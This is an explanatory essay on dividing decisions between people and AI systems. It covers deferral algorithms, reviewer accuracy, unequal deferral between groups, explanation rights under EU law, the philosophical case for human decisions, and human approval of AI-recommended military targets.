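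The value of a software upgrade also depends on which errors it removes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 comparison of two versions of one mammography system, includes cancers that radiologists had found at screening and interval cancers, which came to light later. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%, though some of these are invisible at screening. The software had improved mainly on cancers that people already detect. It is therefore a better substitute for a radiologist, but no more useful alongside one, since it helps most by finding cancers the radiologist would have missed. MASAI used the older version, so an upgrade would not necessarily add much to its results.

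A hospital also has to know that its machine is good before it can conclude that people add little. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone other than its developer had evaluated it. Researchers later evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors couldn't tell how bad the model was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

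## Ways of dividing cases between person and machine

A reviewer who checks every output adds less as the machine improves. An agency can instead choose when she sees the output, which cases she reviews and what the software may settle without her. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who has the last word | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person judges first | The file, then the output once she has recorded an answer | The person | She clings to her first answer |
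| The machine is a second reader | The file, plus an alert if the machine disagrees with her | The person | Both make the same mistake, so no alert appears |
| The machine handles clear cases | Every file goes to the machine, and only the unclear ones go to her | The machine on clear cases, the person on the rest | The machine is confidently wrong, or she is worse than the machine on hard cases |
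| The machine narrows the options | The file and a shortlist of permitted answers | The person, within the shortlist | The right answer isn't on the shortlist |
| The machine supplies what is missing | The file and points that an earlier judgement overlooked | The person | The software leaves out the fact that matters |

### Judging first and second readers

An official who records her own answer before seeing the machine's can't anchor on it, and the agency gets evidence of what she thought without the machine's help. But she has to read every file in full, and she may stick to her answer even when it is wrong, as the radiologists in the knee MRI study usually did.

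A model used as a second reader alerts the official only when it disagrees with her. Suppose the official is right on 75% of claims, the model is right on 84%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, they disagree on 330, and the model is right on 210 of those. They are both wrong on 40 claims, which produce no alert. If the official instead shares 100 of the model's 160 errors, those 100 produce no alert.

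Shared errors matter even more when nobody knows how good the machine is, as with a new model or a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can use a machine's estimate and be sure of doing better, on average, than if she ignored it. They assume she knows how closely its estimates match her own, but not how closely they track the truth. If she can count on some minimum link between its estimates and the truth, and its errors aren't positively correlated with hers, she can safely improve by taking the part of the machine's estimate that she couldn't have predicted from her own and moving her own estimate slightly in that direction.

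If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

shared error < (machine's minimum link with the truth) × (share of the variation in her estimates that is noise).

The shared error and the link with the truth are both covariances. If the minimum link is 0.5, she can tolerate a shared error of up to 0.1 when 20% of the variation in her estimates is noise, and up to 0.3 when 60% is noise. So the people who can safely use such a machine are mostly those whose own judgement is poor, and Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation.

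Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and machine errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first correlation may be partly due to events that no one could have foreseen, which make both forecasts wrong in the same direction. They also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious view or look for what others had missed. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, and in that case the combined forecasts had about 6% less error than the human forecasts alone.

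### Learning to defer

The simplest way to divide cases is for the machine to answer those it is confident about and pass on the rest. In rejection learning, an older form of this method, the designer sets a fixed penalty for each case passed on, regardless of who receives it. If passing on a case counts as 0.2 of an error, the machine answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example of what can go wrong. A program that detects melanoma is unreliable on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should have answered despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed charge with the loss to expect from the person who receives the case, and called the result learning to defer. For each case, the algorithm does the following:

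1. It estimates the expected loss if the machine answers.
2. It estimates the expected loss if the person answers, plus any cost of asking her.
3. It sends the case to whichever has the lower loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all mistakes are equally bad and consulting a person carries no penalty, the best rule is to pass a case to the person when she is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it. In practice, consulting her usually carries a penalty. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for passing on a case at α if the person gets it wrong, plus β for consulting her, whether or not she is right.

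To train such a system, an agency needs records of old cases that include the facts, the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass it on" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the model for the right answer, and also for "pass it on" whenever the person got that case right. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be honest and the official is right about 75% of claims like it. A perfectly trained model would score "honest", "fraud" and "pass it on" in the ratio 90 : 10 : 75, or 51%, 6% and 43%. "Honest" has the highest score, so the machine answers. If the claim were only 60% likely to be honest, the scores would be 34%, 23% and 43%, and the claim would go to the official.

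Training the two parts together also lets a limited model specialise in the cases that the person handles less well, at the expense of the others. On 200 artificial datasets, joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than training a classifier separately and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's. In a test on photographs, Mozannar and Sontag simulated annotators who were 95.2% accurate. Comparing confidence left 79% of the images to the machine and gave 95.1% accuracy, no better than the annotators alone. Joint training left the machine 52% of the images and gave 96.3% accuracy.

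None of these experiments sent the deferred cases to a real person. Madras and colleagues trained a second program to simulate a judge predicting reoffending. In one version, they reversed the simulated judge's predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time. The system learned to send it fewer young defendants, and the best versions were more accurate than either the model or the simulated judge. A real judge's weaknesses are harder to learn because they change with experience, workload and staff turnover. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the problem of experts who vary. A benefits agency would have a further difficulty because, once the machine handles the clear claims, the agency stops collecting evidence of how well its officials would have handled them.

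### When deferral raises accuracy

Suppose a machine is confident about 80% of claims, and is right about 90% of those but only 60% of the others. An official is right about 75% of both kinds. Out of 1,000 claims, the machine alone would get 840 right and the official alone would get 750 right. If the machine decided the claims it was confident about and the official decided the rest, they would get 870 right.

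| | 800 clear claims | 200 unclear claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Official alone | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Deferral | 720 | 150 | 870 |

Deferring unclear claims to the official gives 87% accuracy, against 84% for the machine alone and 75% for the official alone. She is less accurate than the machine overall, but she only has to be more accurate on the claims she receives. Her error rate on these is 25%, compared with the machine's 40%. If she spends 15 minutes on each, the agency pays for 50 hours of work and gets 30 more correct results, or one for every 100 minutes. Deferring an unclear claim lowers the chance of an error by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 15% of what an error costs.

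The result depends on her doing no worse on the claims that are hard for the machine. The next table varies her accuracy on those claims while keeping her overall accuracy at 75%.

| Her accuracy on unclear claims | Her accuracy on clear claims | Accuracy with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 87% |
| 60% | 79% | 84% |
| 55% | 80% | 83% |

An agency that knew only her average would expect 87% in every row. In the last row, it would do worse than if it had left everything to the machine. The result depends on why the claims are hard. If the machine's confidence is low because it can't read the landlord's letter, the official probably has an advantage. If the claimant's records are missing, she may have no evidence to work from either. A system that had learned her error rates would leave the second kind of claim to the machine, but one that used only the machine's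 confidence would send her both.

### Results that no human considered

In the 87% example, four people in five receive a result that no human considered. The machine gets 80 of these 800 results wrong and the official gets 50 of her 200 wrong, so most of the errors are in cases that no human reviewed. If the effects are significant, the agency has made 800 solely automated decisions. In the EU it then needs one of the exceptions to Article 22, and in the UK it generally owes those people the newer safeguards.

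If the agency gave the official all 1,000 files and she decided the clear claims afresh, she would get 600 of them right, compared with the machine's 720. If she reviewed the machine's answers instead, she would improve on them only if she corrected its errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overrode its correct answers. In this example, a review that satisfies the law could easily make the results less accurate.

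A compromise is to automate only approvals, as Norway's immigration directorate does with some applications. Suppose the machine would clearly approve 700 of the 800 claims and clearly refuse 100. If the official decides those 100 herself, nobody is refused a benefit without a human decision, but the number of correct results per 1,000 claims falls from 870 to 855, assuming the accuracy figures stay the same. The 700 approvals may still fall under Article 22 if it covers favourable decisions, but few of those claimants would want to contest them.

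### Unequal deferral between groups

A model tends to be less certain about people who are rare in its training data. Lenders, for example, may hold short or incomplete credit histories for groups they used to turn away. A deferral rule that never mentions race or sex can therefore send cases from some groups to a person much more often than cases from others.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claimants belong to a larger group and 100 to a smaller one. The machine's result is unclear for 15% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller group, which again makes 200 unclear claims. The table shows the accuracy for each group, using the same figures for the machine.

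| | Machine alone | Deferral, official 75% right on unclear claims | Deferral, official 55% right on unclear claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.8% |
| Smaller group | 70.5% | 80.3% | 67.3% |

Deferring cases to the better official halves the gap in accuracy between the groups, but members of the smaller group wait for a human decision more than four times as often as members of the larger group. If the cases go to the weaker official, members of the smaller group wait just as often and the gap in accuracy grows.

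Deferral can also widen a gap between groups even when the person treats them almost equally. Mozannar and Sontag tested software that flags hateful or offensive tweets. The rate of wrongful flags was higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, by 0.226 with the software alone and by 0.03 with a simulated moderator. The gap rose to 0.449 when the system passed on cases by comparing confidence. This could happen if the software is confident in its wrongful flags for one group and keeps those cases, but passes on doubtful cases from the other group, which the moderator corrects. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce the disparity. Testing the software and the staff separately could miss this problem, so an agency has to measure the errors of the whole arrangement.

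*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related design under UK law. A person decides every case, but the software withholds its output when its uncertainty is above a set threshold. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model gives a probability of 0% or 100% and 1 when it gives 50%. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would withhold any score between about 24% and 76%, so an official would see a fraud score of 12% but not one of 40%.

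Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, since uncertainty is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. They argue that longer waits and less consistent decisions amount to such a disadvantage, and that a lender would struggle to justify the rule if it had less harmful options, such as recalibrating the model. The argument is weaker in criminal courts, where the law normally provides for a judge to decide unaided. They also list different thresholds for different groups as an option, but a threshold explicitly based on race might itself be direct discrimination, which a defendant can hardly ever justify.

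Public authorities have a further duty to look for such effects. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant didn't have to prove that it was. An authority that never compares deferral rates between groups could face the same criticism.

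### Slowing the reviewer down

Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction. The official always sees the model's output, with a yellow flag when that output is uncertain. Other kinds of friction delay the output or make her take an extra step to see it. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the official doesn't lose information that might have helped her.

The warning may still harm the people it is meant to protect. An official who sees "low risk" with a yellow flag may treat the flag as a reason to refuse. If the software flagged 65% of one group and 15% of another, and the flags led officials to refuse 10% of the flagged people they would otherwise have approved, officials would refuse 6.5 more people in every 100 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Sargeant and colleagues recognise this danger and cite as evidence the study of overrides by Angelova,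 Dobbie and Yang, which they describe as a study of lenders although it was about bail judges. They also doubt that the written warnings Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores make judges more sceptical.

Sargeant and colleagues argue for friction on legal grounds and ran no experiment to test whether flags improve decisions. A flag could also make an official who approves everything look meaningfully involved, which might let a company stop offering the UK safeguards. They recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the official agreed or disagreed. Those logs would also show whether flags lead to more refusals in one group than another.

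### Narrowing the options

Deferral gives each case wholly to one party. Software can instead rule out the worst answers and leave a person to choose among the rest. In diagnosis, it might produce a prediction set, which is a list designed to include the right answer at a chosen rate. If the list includes the right disease 95% of the time, and a doctor picks the right disease from 90% of the lists that include it, she is right in 85.5% of cases. Her accuracy can't exceed 95%, because she can't choose a disease that isn't on the list.

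Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a wildfire. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a 10-by-10 map to put out. An AI agent scored every burning square, and the system let the player choose only from those whose scores were close enough to the best. A setting between 0 and 1 determined how close the scores had to be. At 0, the player almost always had to take the square the agent scored highest, and at 1 the player could choose any burning square.

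At the best setting, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent alone, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. This is complementarity, and the players didn't have to judge when to trust the machine. The method also limits the risk of doing worse than either party, because the designer can pick whichever setting tests best, and the two ends of the scale reproduce the agent alone and the person alone. But it requires many trials with known results. The players completed 16,000 games, and each game's score was available as soon as it ended. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single toy task and did not examine fairness or safety.

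A benefits agency would gain less from this method. If the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", the shortlist either contains both, which leaves the choice to the official, or contains one, which settles the case. This is the same as deferral. The method differs from deferral only when there are more than two possible answers, such as several levels of home care funding. Even then, if the shortlist omitted someone's proper level, software alone would have denied it to them.

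### Supplying only what is missing

Software can also leave the answer to the person and point out what an earlier judgement missed. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and list findings that would improve on it. Training rewards a finding only if it would make an ideal decision-maker more accurate than the recommendation alone would, so findings that the recommendation already reflects get no reward.

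In one experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group. People who saw only the recommendation were right 49.8% of the time, and those who also saw the model's findings were right 60.9% of the time. A third group saw the direct prediction of a model trained on the same data. In theory this prediction carried the most useful information, but the people who saw it were right only 48.2% of the time. People who saw only the recommendation did no better than chance, so it isn't clear that experts would gain as much from the findings. The "right" answer was the majority vote of a larger group of annotators, so the findings helped people predict a common opinion rather than an independent fact.

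Guo and colleagues also showed findings from radiology reports to two doctors, who thought most of them were relevant. One doctor noticed that the software had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The method is prone to such omissions because it discards findings that occur too rarely in the training data to estimate their value. It would probably discard a broken leg, and it might discard a forged payslip. An official who read the software's list instead of the file could therefore miss the kind of fact that justifies having her there.

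## Reasons, responsibility and the case for a human decision

If a benefits official and a model make the same number of mistakes, the agency can't justify the official's higher cost on grounds of accuracy. A claimant might still object to being refused by software alone. She might want someone to hear her side, to judge her case individually rather than by statistics about a group, to give her reasons, or to take responsibility for the result. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about which of these wishes justifies a right to a human decision.

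### Huq's case against the right

Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers all of these wishes and concludes that none supports a general right like the one in Article 22. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An employee who looked into the result found the mistake. Huq argues that an error in one case doesn't establish a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts also accept that some convictions will be mistaken. He would ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, because adding a reviewer could easily produce more errors overall.

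Two of Huq's examples show how human discretion can make decisions worse. From 2005, the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that had been very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer. Flint is the stronger example, because a pipe is either defective or sound, whereas some of the judges may have been responding to facts that the guidelines ignored.

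Whether review corrects more errors than it introduces depends on which decisions are reviewed. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals but also overturns 10% of the right ones. If she reviews everything, she corrects 25 errors and introduces 95. If only 60 claimants ask for a review, and 40 of them were wrongly refused, she corrects 20 errors and introduces two. Claimants often know that a record is wrong, so their requests can help her find the errors. This advantage shrinks if dishonest claimants ask just as often.

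Huq accepts that people hold information the system lacks, but he prefers audits because individuals are an unreliable safeguard. In the example, ten wrongly refused claimants never ask for a review. However, an audit that found a 5% error rate wouldn't identify the 50 people the agency owed money to, so the agency has reason to use both audits and individual reviews.

He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, and may prefer an impersonal system. This is a good argument against forcing a hearing on her, but a weaker one against a right she can choose not to use.

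Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He calls the idea tentative and leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. Calibration in the statistical sense would not be enough. If 10% of claims are fraudulent, a model that assigns every claim a 10% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated but does not help officials distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones.

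Such a right would protect people from bad systems, but it would offer little to someone wrongly assessed by a good one. Huq would also limit the right to exclude decisions with an ethical or normative element, which he thinks are unsuitable for machines and which include many of the questions that courts resolve. He therefore disagrees with defenders of human judgement mainly about high-volume predictions, such as those in welfare, hiring and bail.

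### Judging the person or the group

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement as the only means of achieving individual justice. Individual justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can't do this because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes the related objection that predictive algorithms in court derive their authority from data about populations, while the law has drawn its credibility from careful evaluation of the individual.

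But people generalise too. An official who has read 500 letters from landlords judges the next one by what she learned from them. Huq adds that software can take in facts about the individual, and an official can rely on statistics. He therefore looks for a difference between kinds of evidence.

He illustrates it with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. A friend believes the screen is blue because she sees it, while the owner, who is out, believes it because the screen is usually blue. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's would have changed if the screen had been another colour, so philosophers call her evidence sensitive to the truth.

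A fraud score based on how similar claimants behaved is like the owner's belief, since the claimant would have received the same score whether or not she had lied. A forged payslip is more like the friend's, because an honest claimant's file would not normally contain one. Huq thinks the difference matters for deterrence, because people who face the same penalty whatever they do have no incentive to obey the law. But he sees deterrence as the state's interest, so he doubts that it gives an individual grounds for complaint.

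That seems to overlook a claimant's interest in being able to avoid a penalty by telling the truth, which a penalty based on a score alone takes away. This interest supports a rule that no agency may find someone guilty of fraud based on a score alone. It doesn't support a right to a human decision, because software that checks a payslip against the employer's records also uses evidence that tracks whether she told the truth. This argument is also weaker for predictions, because whether a defendant will miss a court date next month is not yet a fact that any evidence could track.

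Binns's idea is more persuasive when a case contains something that nobody anticipated. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that decided whether sick people qualified for a carer paid by the state. When the form asked about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. Anyone free to consider the purpose of the question would have seen that this answer was absurd, but the human assessor in the room answered the question as written. Individual justice therefore requires that a person be present and have permission to depart from the form.

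### How a machine changes the question

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise two popular arguments for automation. The "Awful Human Argument" holds that machines should decide because people decide so badly. The "Better Together Argument" holds that people decide better with machines than without them. Solove and Matsumi reply that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so adding a machine can change what the decision is about.

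Sentencing is their main example. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but the length of the sentence depends on what punishment is for. A model can estimate the risk of reoffending, but it can't determine how much that risk should affect the sentence. They also worry about the effect Green described, in which a risk score leads judges to give less weight to everything else. College admissions raise a similar problem. A college may want consistency, some exceptions for unusual applicants and a balanced class, but only consistency is easy to automate.

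They also think that people are bad at reviewing machines' output. In one experiment they cite, the warnings that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores had no significant effect on participants' decisions. An official may also have to justify herself at length if she departs from the output, but not if she agrees with it.

On this second point, Solove and Matsumi are more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, since social workers in the Colorado trial appear to have protected children better when they could see a score. The first objection still stands, because the trial measured injuries and other harm to children and couldn't show whether the workers came to care more about risk and less about, say, keeping a family together.

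Solove and Matsumi even see some value in human inconsistency, because a consistent bias does more damage than an erratic one. If three employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject her 2.7% of the time. If they all use the same model, with the same error rate, all three will reject her 30% of the time. But inconsistency between decision-makers doesn't help someone claiming a benefit, because she can apply to only one agency.

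People who defend opaque models often point out that human minds are opaque too. The textbook chapter argues that this is the wrong comparison. Hiring, lending and admissions decisions are rarely left to one person. Organisations use written criteria, files and appeals because individuals are inscrutable, biased and inconsistent. A model that predicts who will repay a loan replaces the written criteria, so its owner should have to defend it as a rule-maker defends a rule.

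The chapter takes two meanings of "arbitrary" from Creel and Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies the criteria inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the criteria. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary in the second sense. Software largely removes inconsistency, but it can apply a bad criterion to everyone.

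Huq says that a machine's decision does have reasons, because designers built them in when they chose the data and the goal. If so, the agency ought to publish and defend them. In the example of the 12% claim, it would have to explain why it considers a missed fraud five times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The official who reads the file can't explain this, because she didn't choose the ratio.

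### What a judge provides besides a ruling

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks whether software should replace judges altogether. He tests the idea where the case for it looks strongest, in applying the law consistently and as announced. Human judges can be very inconsistent. In a study of the US asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned at random. The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that a computer should be allowed to judge if its written opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as well as human judges' opinions do.

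Tasioulas answers that how a court reaches a ruling matters as well as the ruling itself. He names three values that a human judge can realise and software can realise only partly or not at all: explainability, answerability and reciprocity. All three rest on respect for people as agents who can weigh reasons and act on them.

In his account, an explanation must meet four conditions: it must exist, be understandable to ordinary people, justify the result, and describe what actually produced the result. Software can be accurate without justifying its results. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Another, Lex Machina, predicts the outcome of patent cases from such facts as the names of the judges and law firms. A litigant may find that prediction useful, but her choice of law firm wouldn't justify a ruling against her. Volokh's computer might fail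 the fourth condition, because it could reach a result by statistics and then compose a legal argument for it.

Answerability means that a judge stands behind her ruling. A system's designers are responsible for it in general, but they haven't decided the individual litigant's case. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has found that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of value. Reciprocity is the relationship between a judge and a citizen who guide their conduct by the same law and offer each other reasons.

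Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges also rationalise and some barely listen. He replies that human judging has value because human judges can at least meet these ideals. That is a fair defence of a trial, but it applies less well to an official who has two minutes for each file and a template for her letters, because her workload makes meeting them impossible. On his own reasoning, an agency would do better to offer proper hearings to the claimants who want them than to put an official's signature on every refusal.

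He also accepts that greater accuracy might outweigh all three values, and he would decide the question separately for each area of law. Giving up that accuracy can do serious harm. If judges wrongly refused asylum to 50 people in every 1,000 and software wrongly refused 20, keeping the judges would send 30 more people back to danger so that everyone could have an answerable judge, and those 30 might reasonably object.

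### Explaining the output and explaining the decision

EU law gives people some rights to reasons. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, and that a complicated formula doesn't achieve this. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that claims the information is secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

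Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, doubts that a right to explanation can work for complex models. If a bank uses a simple decision tree, an employee can follow each step from a customer's income to a refusal. For an opaque model, engineers use a second method to approximate the reasons afterwards, and the approximation may be wrong. Douglas would therefore allow full automation only with models that people can interpret.

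The kind of explanation the Court suggested partly avoids this problem. A company can change one entry, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This gives an exact answer even if the model is opaque. But it doesn't explain why that entry should matter, so it meets only some of Tasioulas's conditions.

Even a perfect explanation of a model's output may not explain the decision. Suppose a model gives a claimant a 40% probability of fraud, which would have been 10% if she had kept her last job six months longer. An official reviews her file because of the score, and refuses the claim because a letter from her landlord contradicts the address she gave. If the agency explains only the score, she will spend her appeal arguing about her employment history and lose because of a letter she has never heard of. If it mentions only the letter, she won't learn why the official reviewed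 her file.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits such cases better because it covers significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even when a person takes the decision. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". For this claimant, that should mean telling her that her file went to an investigator because of the score and that the official relied on the letter. But the claimant still depends on the official to be honest about the reasons for the decision. An official who decided to refuse the claim when she saw the 40% could cite the letter afterwards, and the explanation would look complete.

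### Who takes the blame

A person who makes the final decision can also be blamed for it. Elish (2019) observes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this can benefit everyone except that person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects an automated system and those who built it by taking the blame when the system fails, even though she had limited control over it.

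Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A blocked pipe led to an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators relied on other readings, inferred that there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

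The operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". US aviation regulations similarly make pilots responsible for a flight even while software controls nearly everything the aircraft does, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out.

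The Kentucky bail study is compatible with this finding, although it seems to show the opposite. A recommendation of leniency gave judges an excuse if a release went wrong, but that excuse works only as long as people trust the system. Once the system has failed publicly, they ask why the official didn't stop it. An official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong never has an excuse, so one who wants to protect her career will usually agree with it, whatever she thinks of the case.

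*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) looks at the same problem inside organisations. Managers choose the software, while the employees who use it must work faster and remain responsible for the results. The paper distinguishes responsibility, the obligation to carry out a task, from accountability, the liability for making sure it is done properly. A manager can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability. An employee can be responsible for a decision only if she knows enough to question the system.

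Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop guidelines and a digital tool called Vera, which maps who is responsible for what before an organisation introduces a system. The map can reveal a "responsibility vacuum", a task that nobody is responsible for. A map for the agency in the 12% claim example might look like this.

| Choice | Who controls it | What they should have to justify |
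|---|---|---|
| Buying and keeping the model | The head of the agency | Evidence that decisions are better with it |
| The old cases used for training | The modelling team | Whether past findings of fraud were reliable |
| The threshold for investigation | Senior managers | How bad each kind of error is |
| The time allowed for each file | The official's manager | Whether anyone could read the evidence in that time |
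| The finding on this claim | The official | What she made of the payslip and the letter |

An official should answer for ignoring a letter that proved the claimant's address if she had the file, enough time and the authority to disagree. She shouldn't have to answer for the other four rows. Those matter more, because a prejudiced official affects only the files she handles, while a biased model affects every claimant. Adensamer and colleagues call the first "retail bias" and the second "wholesale bias".

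If only "the agency" is blamed, taxpayers pay the compensation and the managers who chose the threshold may notice no difference. A map of responsibilities that names individuals makes it harder for those managers to avoid the consequences. Green's proposal that an agency justify a system publicly before using it would identify them before anything went wrong.

### Recommending a military target

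The stakes are highest when software recommends whom or what to attack. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition. Software that proposes a target for an officer to approve falls outside both definitions, no matter how rarely the officer disagrees. Article 22 has a comparable gap because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

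Suppose a system proposes 100 targets a day, ten of them wrongly, and one officer reviews them all in 50 minutes, spending 30 seconds on each. If she notices a fifth of the errors, she approves eight wrongful attacks. Checking a target properly might mean finding out how old the intelligence is, who is in the building and how many civilians live nearby. If that takes two hours per target, the day's list needs 25 officers working eight-hour shifts.

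In military targeting, human judgement can't serve most of the purposes it serves in a benefits office, because the person targeted can't present her case, read the reasons or appeal. The remaining reasons for having a human decide are the judgement itself and responsibility for it. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The outcome of an attack can't show whether an officer weighed the two correctly, so a more accurate model can't take over that part of the officer's task.

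Huq is sceptical of a general right to a human decision, but sees a possible reason to keep people involved in the use of drones. Full automation makes each use of force cheaper, so a state may use force more often. If a human role reduced the number of attacks without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks there might be an obligation to keep it. On this argument, an officer who approves targets is valuable partly because she is slow. A recommendation system that lets her approve a target in 30 seconds removes most of that benefit, even though she still gives the approval. It also makes her an obvious moral crumple zone, because she could be blamed for mistakes she missed even though the commander who set the pace had more control over how many she would miss.

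Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding international rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or are designed to target people, and restrict the rest. It has also said that software used to support military decisions should not displace the legal judgements that people have to make. The US has relied more on its own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US-led declaration of 2023, endorsed by more than 50 states, covers decision-support systems but isn't binding.

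In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that set up further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where an expert group has a mandate to report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its draft text concerns systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty on those lines might therefore not cover an officer who has 50 minutes to review 100 targeting recommendations, and the existing law of armed conflict would still govern that case.
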